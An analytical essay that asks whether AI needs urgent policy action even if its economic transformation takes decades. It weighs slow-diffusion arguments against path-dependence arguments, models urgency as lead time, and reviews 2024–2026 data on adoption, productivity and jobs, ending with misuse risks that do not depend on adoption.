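# Does AI call for urgent action now if its transformation takes decades?

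## The two arguments and what "urgent" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a matter of general politics only after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments, companies and scholars have disagreed ever since about how quickly to respond. Much of the disagreement seems to be about dates. Some people expect AI to remake work, science and government within a few years, while others expect equally large changes to take decades, as they did with electricity. But how soon people must act is a separate question from how soon AI will transform the world. Someone who is sure that the transformation will take until the 2040s may still be late in preparing for it.

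A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution. Winter and Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, use nearly this definition in *Radical Optionality* (2026), which asks how governments should prepare for a technology that nobody can yet describe. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about catastrophic risks, uses a different threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026): AI that could take over the world if its aims diverged from human ones, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives his date for the "full automation of remote work". Two people can therefore name different years without disagreeing. The near term here means the next three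 to five years counted from late 2026, ending between late 2029 and late 2031.

### The slow-change argument

The argument for patience has four premises:

1. AI will change the world only modestly in the near term.
2. Modest change brings only modest danger in the near term.
3. People can correct mistakes as they learn from them.
4. Early action is costly, or likely to be wrong.

Concern about AI, and action on it, should therefore be moderate.

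Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University have supplied much of the material for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They expect that "transformative economic and societal impacts will be slow (on the timescale of decades)". Their reason is that a new method has a long way to travel before it changes anything. Researchers invent it; companies turn it into products; individuals and firms decide to adopt the products; and then comes diffusion, the spread of the technology through firms, institutions and habits, which may require new workplaces, norms and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not produce a sudden change outside it. (How well this account fits the record of the past two years is a matter for evidence, and the evidence is mixed.)

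The inference from modest change to modest danger depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI's benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less while laboratories are developing it. If that is right, slow deployment also slows the danger. But if some dangers arise before deployment, someone could correctly predict AI's economic effects and still be wrong about its safety.

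Their example of correcting mistakes is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices to which automated high-frequency trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators responded with new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt a market when prices move too far. Nobody had to foresee the crash to make a repeat less likely. The example is fair for harms that show themselves quickly and leave regulators able to act, but it is weak evidence about harms that build up unseen or a first accident too large to learn from.

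Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures designed to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Early rules have gone wrong before. Winter and Bullock, who are much more worried about transformative AI, cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which the United States government tried to regulate home taping in advance. The personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once.

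The two Princeton authors make only part of this argument. Calling AI "normal" does not mean they think it unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They describe what they take to be the median outcome and attach no probabilities to the others. They oppose drastic intervention, but they want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and to build resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Other people conclude from their timetable that concern should be moderate in general, and that conclusion needs all four premises.

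### The early-choices argument

The argument on the other side is shorter:

1. Outcomes twenty years from now depend on choices that people make at present.
2. Those choices become hard to reverse.
3. People can recognise the better choices now.

Action is therefore urgent.

Ord gives a small example of this dependence. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before writing, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord did not know what that meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and several governments compete for their advice. If Dafoe had waited for this demand to appear, few people would have been able to meet it. This useful field took a decade to grow, and the same reasoning applies to bad arrangements, which also grow. Both are cases of path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on earlier choices or accidents, and not only on the present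 merits of the options. When leaving the chosen path has become very difficult or impossible, the result is called lock-in.

Public appeals often make the same argument more briefly. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes a letter from Stanford whose signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, say that AI may become radically more powerful over ten years and bring an economic transformation larger than the industrial revolution. They conclude that governments and industry must build the incentives, guardrails and institutions to steer it, "starting now". But the prospect of a change that unfolds over ten years does not by itself show that this work should begin this year.

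The difficulty of reversing a choice can also be a reason to delay it. Winter and Bullock observe that regulatory regimes are harder to change and more path-dependent than one might expect, so they warn against detailed rules now, since a government that commits itself to the wrong approach will struggle to change course. They want governments to build expertise, channels of information and flexible legal powers now, and leave most of the substantive rules until the need is clear. Difficulty of reversal increases both the value of a good early choice and the damage from a bad one. The case for choosing early therefore depends on whether people can tell good choices from bad ones in advance, which is the premise that advocates of early action defend least often.

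The early-choices argument does not require fast change. Someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable of decades and still hold that the next few years matter most because they come first. The arguments conflict instead over whether people will be able to correct their mistakes later, and whether present knowledge is good enough to act on. The answers may well differ from one choice to another. A rule about labelling chatbots is easier to reverse than a treaty, and releasing a model for anyone to download is harder to reverse than either.

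### How "long" timelines became short

The vocabulary of the debate has shifted so much that older statements about urgency can mislead. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the shift in an April 2025 essay titled "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short".

Toner's essay recounts that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as ten or twenty years. This was a bold claim at the time, and Toner points to a 2016 post that spent 8,500 words justifying a probability of more than 10 per cent by 2036. People with short timelines also argued that work should begin at once on safety research, international agreement on what was too dangerous to build, and better security at the leading companies, because these could take years or decades to achieve. People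 with "long timelines" replied that nothing suggested very advanced AI within, say, thirty years, so it made sense to ignore such worries and address the harms of existing systems, such as bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

Toner is right that this was a sensible debate, but the labels have since changed meaning. Ord, retelling her essay, notes that "short" has come to mean something like the next five years. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known forecaster of short timelines. In early 2025 he expected AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. "Long" has come to mean ten or twenty years. Erdil, Ord's example of long timelines, has a median of 2045. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor, makes the same point about their forecast: before ChatGPT,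 most people would have thought "decades" quite fast.

So ten years ago, some people cited the same span of time as a reason to start immediately that others now cite as a reason for calm. This does not prove the earlier advocates right, but saying that transformative AI is fifteen years off does not answer them, because they assumed it would take that long.

The shift in opinion may not be widespread. Under the copy of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that it was people in technology circles whose timelines had shortened. The reader described a roomful of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes". One anecdote doesn't show whether the physicists were right, but it is a useful reminder that "everyone's timelines are shorter" describes only the people who make such forecasts.

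### Urgency as a date

In ordinary speech, "urgent" can mean that much is at stake, that an event is likely, that it is close, or that there is no time to lose. Any of these can be true without the others. Importance is how much is at stake if the event happens, probability is how likely it is to happen, and nearness is how soon it would happen. Urgency is how soon people must start a measure for it to work in time. A general election a year from now is important, certain and near, but ordering the ballot papers is not yet urgent because printing them takes only weeks.

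A problem can also be distant and yet urgent. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher, who had compared worry about superintelligence to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell argued that the right time to worry depends both on when a problem will occur and on how long it will take to prepare a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to strike the Earth in 2069, no one would propose waiting until 2068 to prepare. The analogy favors his side a little, because the asteroid has a known date and a known effect, and transformative AI has neither. But it still shows that a problem's distance alone doesn't justify waiting.

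His point fits in one line:

latest starting date = date by which the protection must work − lead time

The lead time is how long a measure takes to have an effect once it is started. Project managers call the time between today and the latest starting date "slack", which is how long a task can be delayed before it holds up everything else. The less slack a measure has, the more urgent it is, and a measure with negative slack is overdue.

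Lead times in politics are long. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* (2026), gives the example of SB 53, a Californian law that requires the developers of the most advanced AI systems to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. The legislature passed it in September 2025, 34 months after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. This is only a rough guide to lead time, because the count starts well before anyone had drafted the bill and ends before the law took effect. A frightened legislature might also move faster. Still, three years is a reasonable working figure for a modest law like SB 53, which mainly asks companies for transparency. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an influence. An institution that must train its own experts and earn the trust of governments might take fifteen years,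 though that number is only an assumption.

The table applies the formula to these lead times and to three dates: 2030 (Amodei's outer limit), 2038 (the median of Ord's own estimate) and 2046 (twenty years from now).

| Lead time | Needed by 2030 | Needed by 2038 | Needed by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (a modest law) | start by 2027 | start by 2035 | start by 2043 |
| 5 years (a book) | start by 2025 | start by 2033 | start by 2041 |
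| 15 years (a new institution) | start by 2015 | start by 2023 | start by 2031 |

If society needs the modest law by 2038, legislators can wait almost nine years before starting and may do better by waiting. If society needs it by 2030, they must begin within months. Work on the slow institution should have started in 2023 for it to be ready by 2038. Even if society doesn't need that institution until 2046, its founders would have to begin by 2031, at the edge of the near term. A late transformation makes some measures less urgent but leaves others overdue, so knowing that "we have decades" is not enough to tell which measures can wait.

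Lead times also add up when one measure has to wait for another. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei proposed starting with transparency laws, which would give legislators the evidence for stricter, binding ones. Hashim objects in Transformer that this order does not fit Amodei's own timeline, which puts "powerful AI" one or two years away. A rough calculation supports the objection. If work on a binding law had begun the day SB 53 passed, and had also taken 34 months, the law would pass in July 2028, after the period Amodei had in mind. On a timeline that runs to 2038, the same sequence would finish with nearly ten years to spare, and there would be a good case for its caution.

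A protection sometimes has to work before the danger arrives. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) pointed out that large quantum computers will break the public-key encryption in common use, that the move to safer methods should not be expected to be quick, and that systems meant to keep secrets for a long time must move even sooner. An eavesdropper can record a message today and read it once the machine exists. If a secret has to last ten years and the machine arrives in 2040, the new encryption must be in place by 2030, and a migration that takes seven years must begin in 2023. The early-choices argument has the same structure. If a standard or a legal regime for AI will become hard to change in 2030, the formula should use 2030, even if the worst effects do not appear until 2046. The claim that choices become hard to reverse supports urgency only when it comes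 with such a date, because a choice that hardens in 2045 leaves plenty of time to think.

Both quantities in the formula are uncertain. Russell says his imagined astronomers would start at once, partly because no one can tell in advance how long the work will take. Winter and Bullock make a similar point about governments, which need years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers that are flexible enough. They fear that a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will be too late for a proportionate response. An overdue measure can still be useful, though. If work on the fifteen-year institution began in late 2026, the institution would be ready in 2041, three years too late for a transformation in 2038. But Ord puts half of the probability after 2038, and the institution would be ready in time for a transformation in many of those later years.

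## Will the next few years bring only modest change?

The slow-change argument starts from a forecast that AI will change the world only modestly between now and about 2030. Part of that forecast can already be checked for the economy and working life, because statisticians and economists have been counting firms, hours and jobs since ChatGPT appeared. So far the counts fit the forecast fairly well, but they are much weaker evidence about what happens after that date, because of how technologies spread.

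"Modest" here means change of a size that economies routinely absorb, such as a few tenths of a percentage point added to annual productivity growth. Such a change can still be painful for the people it affects first.

### What slows each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor see a speed limit at each of their four stages. Invention, the first stage, is slowed because researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades, and because computing power is expensive. But their argument doesn't depend on these limits to invention, because they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

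The need for reliability slows the second stage, innovation. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more realistic driving, which yields better data for improving the software. That loop has taken more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers cannot simply run it faster. Innovation is also slow because much of what an organisation knows has never been written down. Developers have to learn this tacit knowledge sector by sector and sometimes firm by firm, and firms may not want to share their data.

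Safety and regulation slow adoption most where errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs used in training was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a sign that the doctor already suspected sepsis. They also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Regulation requires some of this caution. The Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices in the United States, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems.

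This is good evidence about hospitals and courts, but it is less useful for office work, where people can use a chatbot to draft, search or write code without anyone's approval. For that kind of work, the argument depends on the difference between having a tool and using it. One study found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The same study found that adoption was faster than for the personal computer, which had reached 20 per cent of adults three years after its mass-market launch. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive and a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, so generative AI may have spread more slowly when measured by hours of use.

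Diffusion is the slowest stage in their account because it requires organisations to change their structure. They base this claim mainly on the history of electricity.

### Forty years from the power station to the productive factory

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) explained computers' small effect on productivity by arguing that electricity had once been just as disappointing. As History News Network recounts, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. In 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3 per cent of homes had electric light. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach half.

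The way steam-powered factories worked helps explain the delay. A single large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts down to the machines, all at the same speed. Because it was hard to carry power far this way, owners stacked several floors around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them, often out of the order in which work passed between them.

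Factory owners first used electricity only to replace the engine, leaving the shafts, belts and building as they were. The blogger Antoine Buteau, in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, notes that this swap produced almost no measurable gain. The gain came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own small motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged along the flow of materials. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, followed the change from 1880 to 1930 and concluded that the energy saved mattered less than the increase in output per unit of labour and capital.

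Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT* quotes David, who attributes the slow pace to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". A mill built around a steam engine might have decades of use left, so its owner would have lost money by pulling it down to get better motors. People also had to learn how to run the new kind of factory. Workers had more autonomy in it, so employers needed different ways of hiring and training, which firms across many industries worked out by trial and error.

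When the gains came, they were large. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that productivity in American manufacturing grew markedly faster after the First World War. They traced this acceleration to the new factory regime, which saved buildings and equipment as well as labour. The acceleration was the main reason total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, rose across the private economy.

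The comparison with AI is weaker in one respect. Most of the delay in electrification came from durable buildings, and a law firm does not have to rebuild its offices to use a language model. It does have to change how it divides and checks work, and perhaps how it charges for it. These habits can also be durable, but nobody knows whether they last as long as buildings. So electrification helps explain why gains lag behind a technology, but it can't reliably tell us how many years the lag will last for AI.

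### Why measured productivity may dip first

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson modelled this kind of history in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They start from the fact that statisticians count a firm's purchase of a machine as investment, but mostly miss the lasting benefits the firm gets from spending the same money on reorganising its work, retraining staff or cleaning up its data.

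Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity has dropped by 10 per cent, even though the ten workers were producing something valuable, a better-organised firm. Two years later the redesign is finished, and all 100 workers are back at their usual work, making 115 units. Measured productivity now overstates true productivity, because part of the increase is a return on an investment that never appeared in the accounts. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a J.

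The model expresses the error approximately as follows:

measured growth − true growth ≈ (income share of hidden capital × its growth) − (output share of hidden investment × its growth)

The difference is negative early on, when hidden investment is growing quickly and there is little hidden capital to earn a return, and later becomes positive. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to computer hardware and software in the United States and estimated that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure.

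The J-curve is a sensible account, but it suits optimists a little too well, since money wasted on AI would produce the same dip. The two cases differ in whether the firms that reorganise gain more than the others, and some early evidence suggests that they do. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* describes a study, published in November 2026, in which Anthropic's economists interviewed people at 58 American companies. The economists scored close to 300 uses of AI by the value the company reported and by how much it had to reorganise. The most valuable uses almost always required changes to processes, roles or reporting lines, and handing out licences and waiting rarely worked. However, all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the researchers chose them for variety rather than as a representative sample.

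### How far AI had spread by late 2026

The longest regular count comes from the United States Census Bureau, which surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, writing to 200,000 every two weeks so that each answers about every twelve weeks. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", and then began to ask about use "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose office drafts letters with a chatbot could well have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

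The new question produced a much higher figure. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, calculates that adoption under the old question grew by 3.9 percentage points, or 68 per cent, in the year to September 2025, which implies a level just under 10 per cent. Under the new question, about 18 per cent of firms said yes by the end of the year. Because the question changed, that jump should not be read as growth. Adoption has since grown steadily, from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to the table in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which the consultancy Kent Applied keeps using the Bureau's data.

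The Bureau then changed the question again, and since 19 October 2026, under an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence. The share answering yes slipped to 24.2 per cent and then rose to 25.0. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent in the first survey with the new wording, though nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. It will take some months to tell whether the trend has changed.

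Firms have been good at predicting their own adoption of AI. In the Census Bureau working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18 per cent of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and 22 per cent expected to within six months. By the end of June, 21.7 per cent did. The paper's 18 per cent figure rises to 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees.

Other surveys ask people about themselves. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports on the December 2026 *Economic Outlook* of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which used a survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses* gives the results of a European Central Bank survey of August 2026. Between them, these sources allow almost any description of AI's spread:

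| Who and what | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in most OECD and G20 countries who use generative AI at least occasionally | 2026 | 60–75% | Nairametrics |
| Eurozone workers who use AI at work at least weekly | August 2026 | 44% | Hürriyet Daily News |
| American workers who use generative AI at work at all | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| American firms with 250 or more employees that use AI | October 2026 | 41% | Willison |
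| All American firms with employees that use AI | October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| Eurozone workers who use AI at work daily | August 2026 | 18% | Hürriyet Daily News |
| American workers who use generative AI at work daily | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |
| Individuals in the OECD's survey who use generative AI for work daily | 2026 | under 10% | Nairametrics |

Most of the spread in these numbers comes from differences in what counts as use. In rich countries, it is now common to try a chatbot, but it is still only a minority who rely on one every working day.

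Even fewer firms have rebuilt their work around AI, and this figure matters most if the lesson from electrification holds. The OECD found that many businesses use basic, off-the-shelf tools for isolated tasks. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a survey of 2,473 small firms whose owners had attended a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these firms, 86 per cent used AI but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations, and people who sign up for such a programme are probably keener than most. Market Business News' *Most emerging-market firms in an IFC survey use AI* summarises an International Finance Corporation survey of investor-backed firms in emerging markets, in which 10 per cent of the firms using AI internally had embedded it across their core processes.

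Large companies are scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, faster than smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were doing so, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026). Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

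### Productivity and jobs so far

The best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect is that of Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). His method is a multiplication. He estimated that over ten years firms would profitably use AI for tasks making up about 4.6 per cent of the economy, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4 per cent on average:

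0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Total factor productivity would therefore be about 0.66 per cent higher after ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The multiplication is sound, but the inputs are out of date. Acemoglu based the cost savings on experiments with AI models from 2022 and 2023. He also left out any effect of AI on scientific discovery.

The OECD estimates more recently that AI adoption to date could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Nairametrics. That is three to nine times Acemoglu's annual rate, but the OECD warns that the gain may take time while firms reorganise production and make the other investments AI requires. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that labour productivity was higher where more European firms had adopted AI between 2021 and 2025, especially for image recognition and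 process automation. Her method accounts for lasting differences between the places and sectors she compares, but it cannot rule out that firms doing well for other reasons bought more AI.

Executives have noticed little effect from AI so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 per cent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes an October 2026 revision of the paper that covers nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. By then 78 per cent of firms used AI, and executives credited it with 0.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. In the earlier version, they expected AI to raise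 productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, a little under half a point a year. If they are right, the yearly effect will more than double but remain modest.

The averages could hide larger changes for particular groups. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used records from the payroll company ADP. They first reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed occupations. Critics objected that interest rates rose and technology companies cut hiring at about the same time, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. The economists replied that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and when they compared workers within the same firm.

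A Danish study, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), comes closer to identifying the cause because it shows which firms use AI. It matches an official survey of firms to a register of every wage payment in the country, and compares employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's previous trend. Relative to firms that had not adopted AI, employment at the adopters was 6 per cent below trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired less but did not lay off more people. Hiring in exposed occupations was 25 per cent below trend, against 7 per cent in other occupations. Some of these firms may have adopted AI because they already planned to hire less, which the comparison with their own past would not reveal.

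The effect is too small to see in the Danish economy as a whole. Industries exposed to AI did lose jobs, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption. Similarly, only two of the 58 companies in the American interviews said that AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job, though about two thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. A modest change can therefore mean that most employees keep their jobs while graduates looking for their first one find fewer openings.

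Other figures point to faster change. OpenAI's research report *The demand for frontier intelligence* shows business users sending 3.5 times as many requests to its most capable models in November 2026 as in April, while all requests per user rose 1.4 times. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags AI adoption gap in Europe* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that weekly use of agents by small and medium-sized firms in the European Union grew more than eightfold between May and early October. These are a seller's figures about its own customers, and they start from a low base. The growth is probably real, but requests and subscriptions are inputs to work. Rising usage and revenue show that customers find AI worth paying for, but not how much more they produce.

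### Both forecasts on one curve

Slow adoption now and sweeping change in twenty years may seem to be rival predictions, but a single curve can contain both. Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which looks like a stretched S. Few people adopt at first, then growth feeds on itself as users and suppliers learn from one another, and finally it slows as the remaining non-users run out. The share of adopters in year *t* is

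share = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

where *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and *k* sets the speed.

Suppose a hypothetical technology that everyone will eventually adopt takes 15 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent adoption and reaches 50 per cent in year 20. Going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 2 ln 9 / *k* years, so *k* is about 0.293. A second technology has the same *k* but a ceiling of only 20 per cent, perhaps because it is useful for a limited set of jobs, and it reaches half that ceiling in year 14.5.

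| Year | Everyone adopts in the end | One in five adopts in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 15 | 18.8% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 25 | 81.2% | 19.1% |

In year 5, the two adoption rates are identical to one decimal place. Even in year 10 they differ by less than a percentage point, which a survey could easily miss, although one of the two technologies will go on to be transformative. Early adoption figures are therefore a very poor guide to where a technology will end up. Slow adoption of AI doesn't show that it will never amount to much, or that a revolution is beginning.

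The table also shows why "modest in the next five years" depends on the starting point. The successful technology gains 4 percentage points between years 5 and 10, and 31 between years 15 and 20. Where AI stands on such a curve depends on what one counts. AI was used in 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours in 2024, which would put it between years 2 and 9, with a period of slow growth still ahead. A quarter of American firms now report some use, which would put it at about year 16, just before the steepest part.

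The Census share is also rising faster than in the example. If it kept rising along a logistic curve at the past year's pace, with a ceiling of 100 per cent, it would pass half around the end of 2028 and take only about nine years to go from 10 to 90 per cent. Less than a year of data cannot support much confidence in this projection, and "some use" can mean very little. But the trend suggests that superficial adoption may become nearly universal during the near term or soon after, while the reorganisation that makes adoption worthwhile follows at a pace nobody has measured well.

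Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, said that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. One explanation for this pattern, known as Amara's law, is that adoption follows a logistic curve. Suppose an enthusiast correctly forecasts 50 per cent adoption in year 20 but assumes straight-line growth. The enthusiast expects 12.5 per cent in year 5, but actual adoption is 1.2 per cent. By year 10 the forecast is 25 per cent, actual adoption is 5 per cent, and disappointed people have stopped listening to the enthusiast. In year 25 the straight-line forecast is 62.5 per cent, but actual adoption has already reached 81 per cent.

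Amara's law rests on a biased sample, though, because people remember it for technologies that succeeded, such as the internet, and forget the many whose long-run effects were as small as their short-run ones. On the curve with the low ceiling, the enthusiast is wrong in year 5 and stays wrong. So the law can't show that AI will be transformative, although it does imply that a disappointing start is no evidence against it.

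### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

Critics of the slow-diffusion account expect a shorter delay for two main reasons. First, AI may make its own adoption easier, because unlike the dynamo, which could not redesign a factory, it can help to write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, draft the new procedures and train the staff. Second, AI models are improving much faster than earlier technologies did, so a task that AI does too unreliably to be delegated this year may be safe to delegate next year.

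Both points have some support in the evidence. Nearly a third of respondents to McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it in-house with AI coding tools. In OpenAI's data, business departments tended to increase their use of new models faster when those models did better on the departments' typical tasks. The correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, however, so better models seem to speed up adoption somewhat but would explain only about 12% of the variation between departments.

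Narayanan answered the objection in a 2026 interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk for Persuasion, using software engineering as his example. He said AI already writes most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers is still growing, if perhaps more slowly than before. To explain this, he and Kapoor divide intellectual work into deciding what to do, executing it and delivering the result, with about a third of the effort in each. They say AI reduces the time spent on execution, and the other two parts, which include choosing the problem, checking the work and answering for it if it fails, have grown to fill that time. Anthropic's interviewers similarly heard that gains from faster coding stalled wherever reviewing the code or closing deals did not keep up. One company tried to double the output of its expert reviewers with an automated approval process, but the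 reviewers resisted.

If AI made execution instantaneous and left the other two thirds of the work untouched, the same work would take two thirds of the time, so output per hour would rise by half. That would be a large gain for a single profession, but it would be far from abolishing it. Mounk replied in the interview that AI need not stay limited to execution. He suggested that within three, five or ten years agents might judge which problems are worth solving and test their own work, and that new companies might be organised around AI from the start. Narayanan called this a key point of disagreement with critics who accept his timescale but expect a larger transformation. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that businesses will keep people in charge because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable, and that human work will shift towards specifying tasks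 and supervising machines. This is a plausible reason to expect people to remain employed, but a less convincing reason to expect slow change, because it relies on AI continuing to make errors that rapid improvement would reduce.

New companies are the harder problem for the comparison with electricity. Owners of old mills put off electrifying because their mills still worked, but someone building a new factory in 1920 had nothing to tear down, and neither do firms founded today. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use of AI at younger firms, and Allen cites research showing that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023. Still, young firms employ few people at first, and they need years to win customers from large firms, which keep their contracts, licences and reputations even when a better method arrives. If the forecast of modest change proves wrong before 2031, it will probably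 do so first in software and similar services, where a new firm needs little capital and no regulator's permission, and only later in hospitals, schools and construction.

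## Dangers that do not wait for adoption

Even if firms take decades to reorganise around AI, it could be dangerous in the meantime. The slow-change argument assumes that slow economic change means little near-term danger, but Narayanan and Kapoor, the two scholars who did most to establish the slow timetable, do not assume this for deliberate misuse. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal needs only one working tool and one badly protected target, and can skip the changes to people's work that a company must make to gain from AI.

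Narayanan and Kapoor were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about the economy. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) praised their original essay as one of the best pieces of writing on AI. He noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose jobs had seemed vulnerable. By their account, he disagrees with them about risk. He points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, argues that AI acquires dangerous abilities that its developers do not foresee, and concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. So he treats AI as a normal technology in its economic effects but not in its security risks, and the economic evidence does not rule that out.

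Narayanan and Kapoor reply that misuse depends on the balance of offence and defence, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Their main example is software that finds security flaws automatically. Fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, have for years found flaws on a scale that no human can match. Anyone can download them, including criminals, yet they became mainly tools of defence because defenders funded much of their development and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. In biology, they argue, an attacker who has the information still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from a text, and society can put obstacles in the way of each.

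Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time when worms first spread through the internet, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines. They think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

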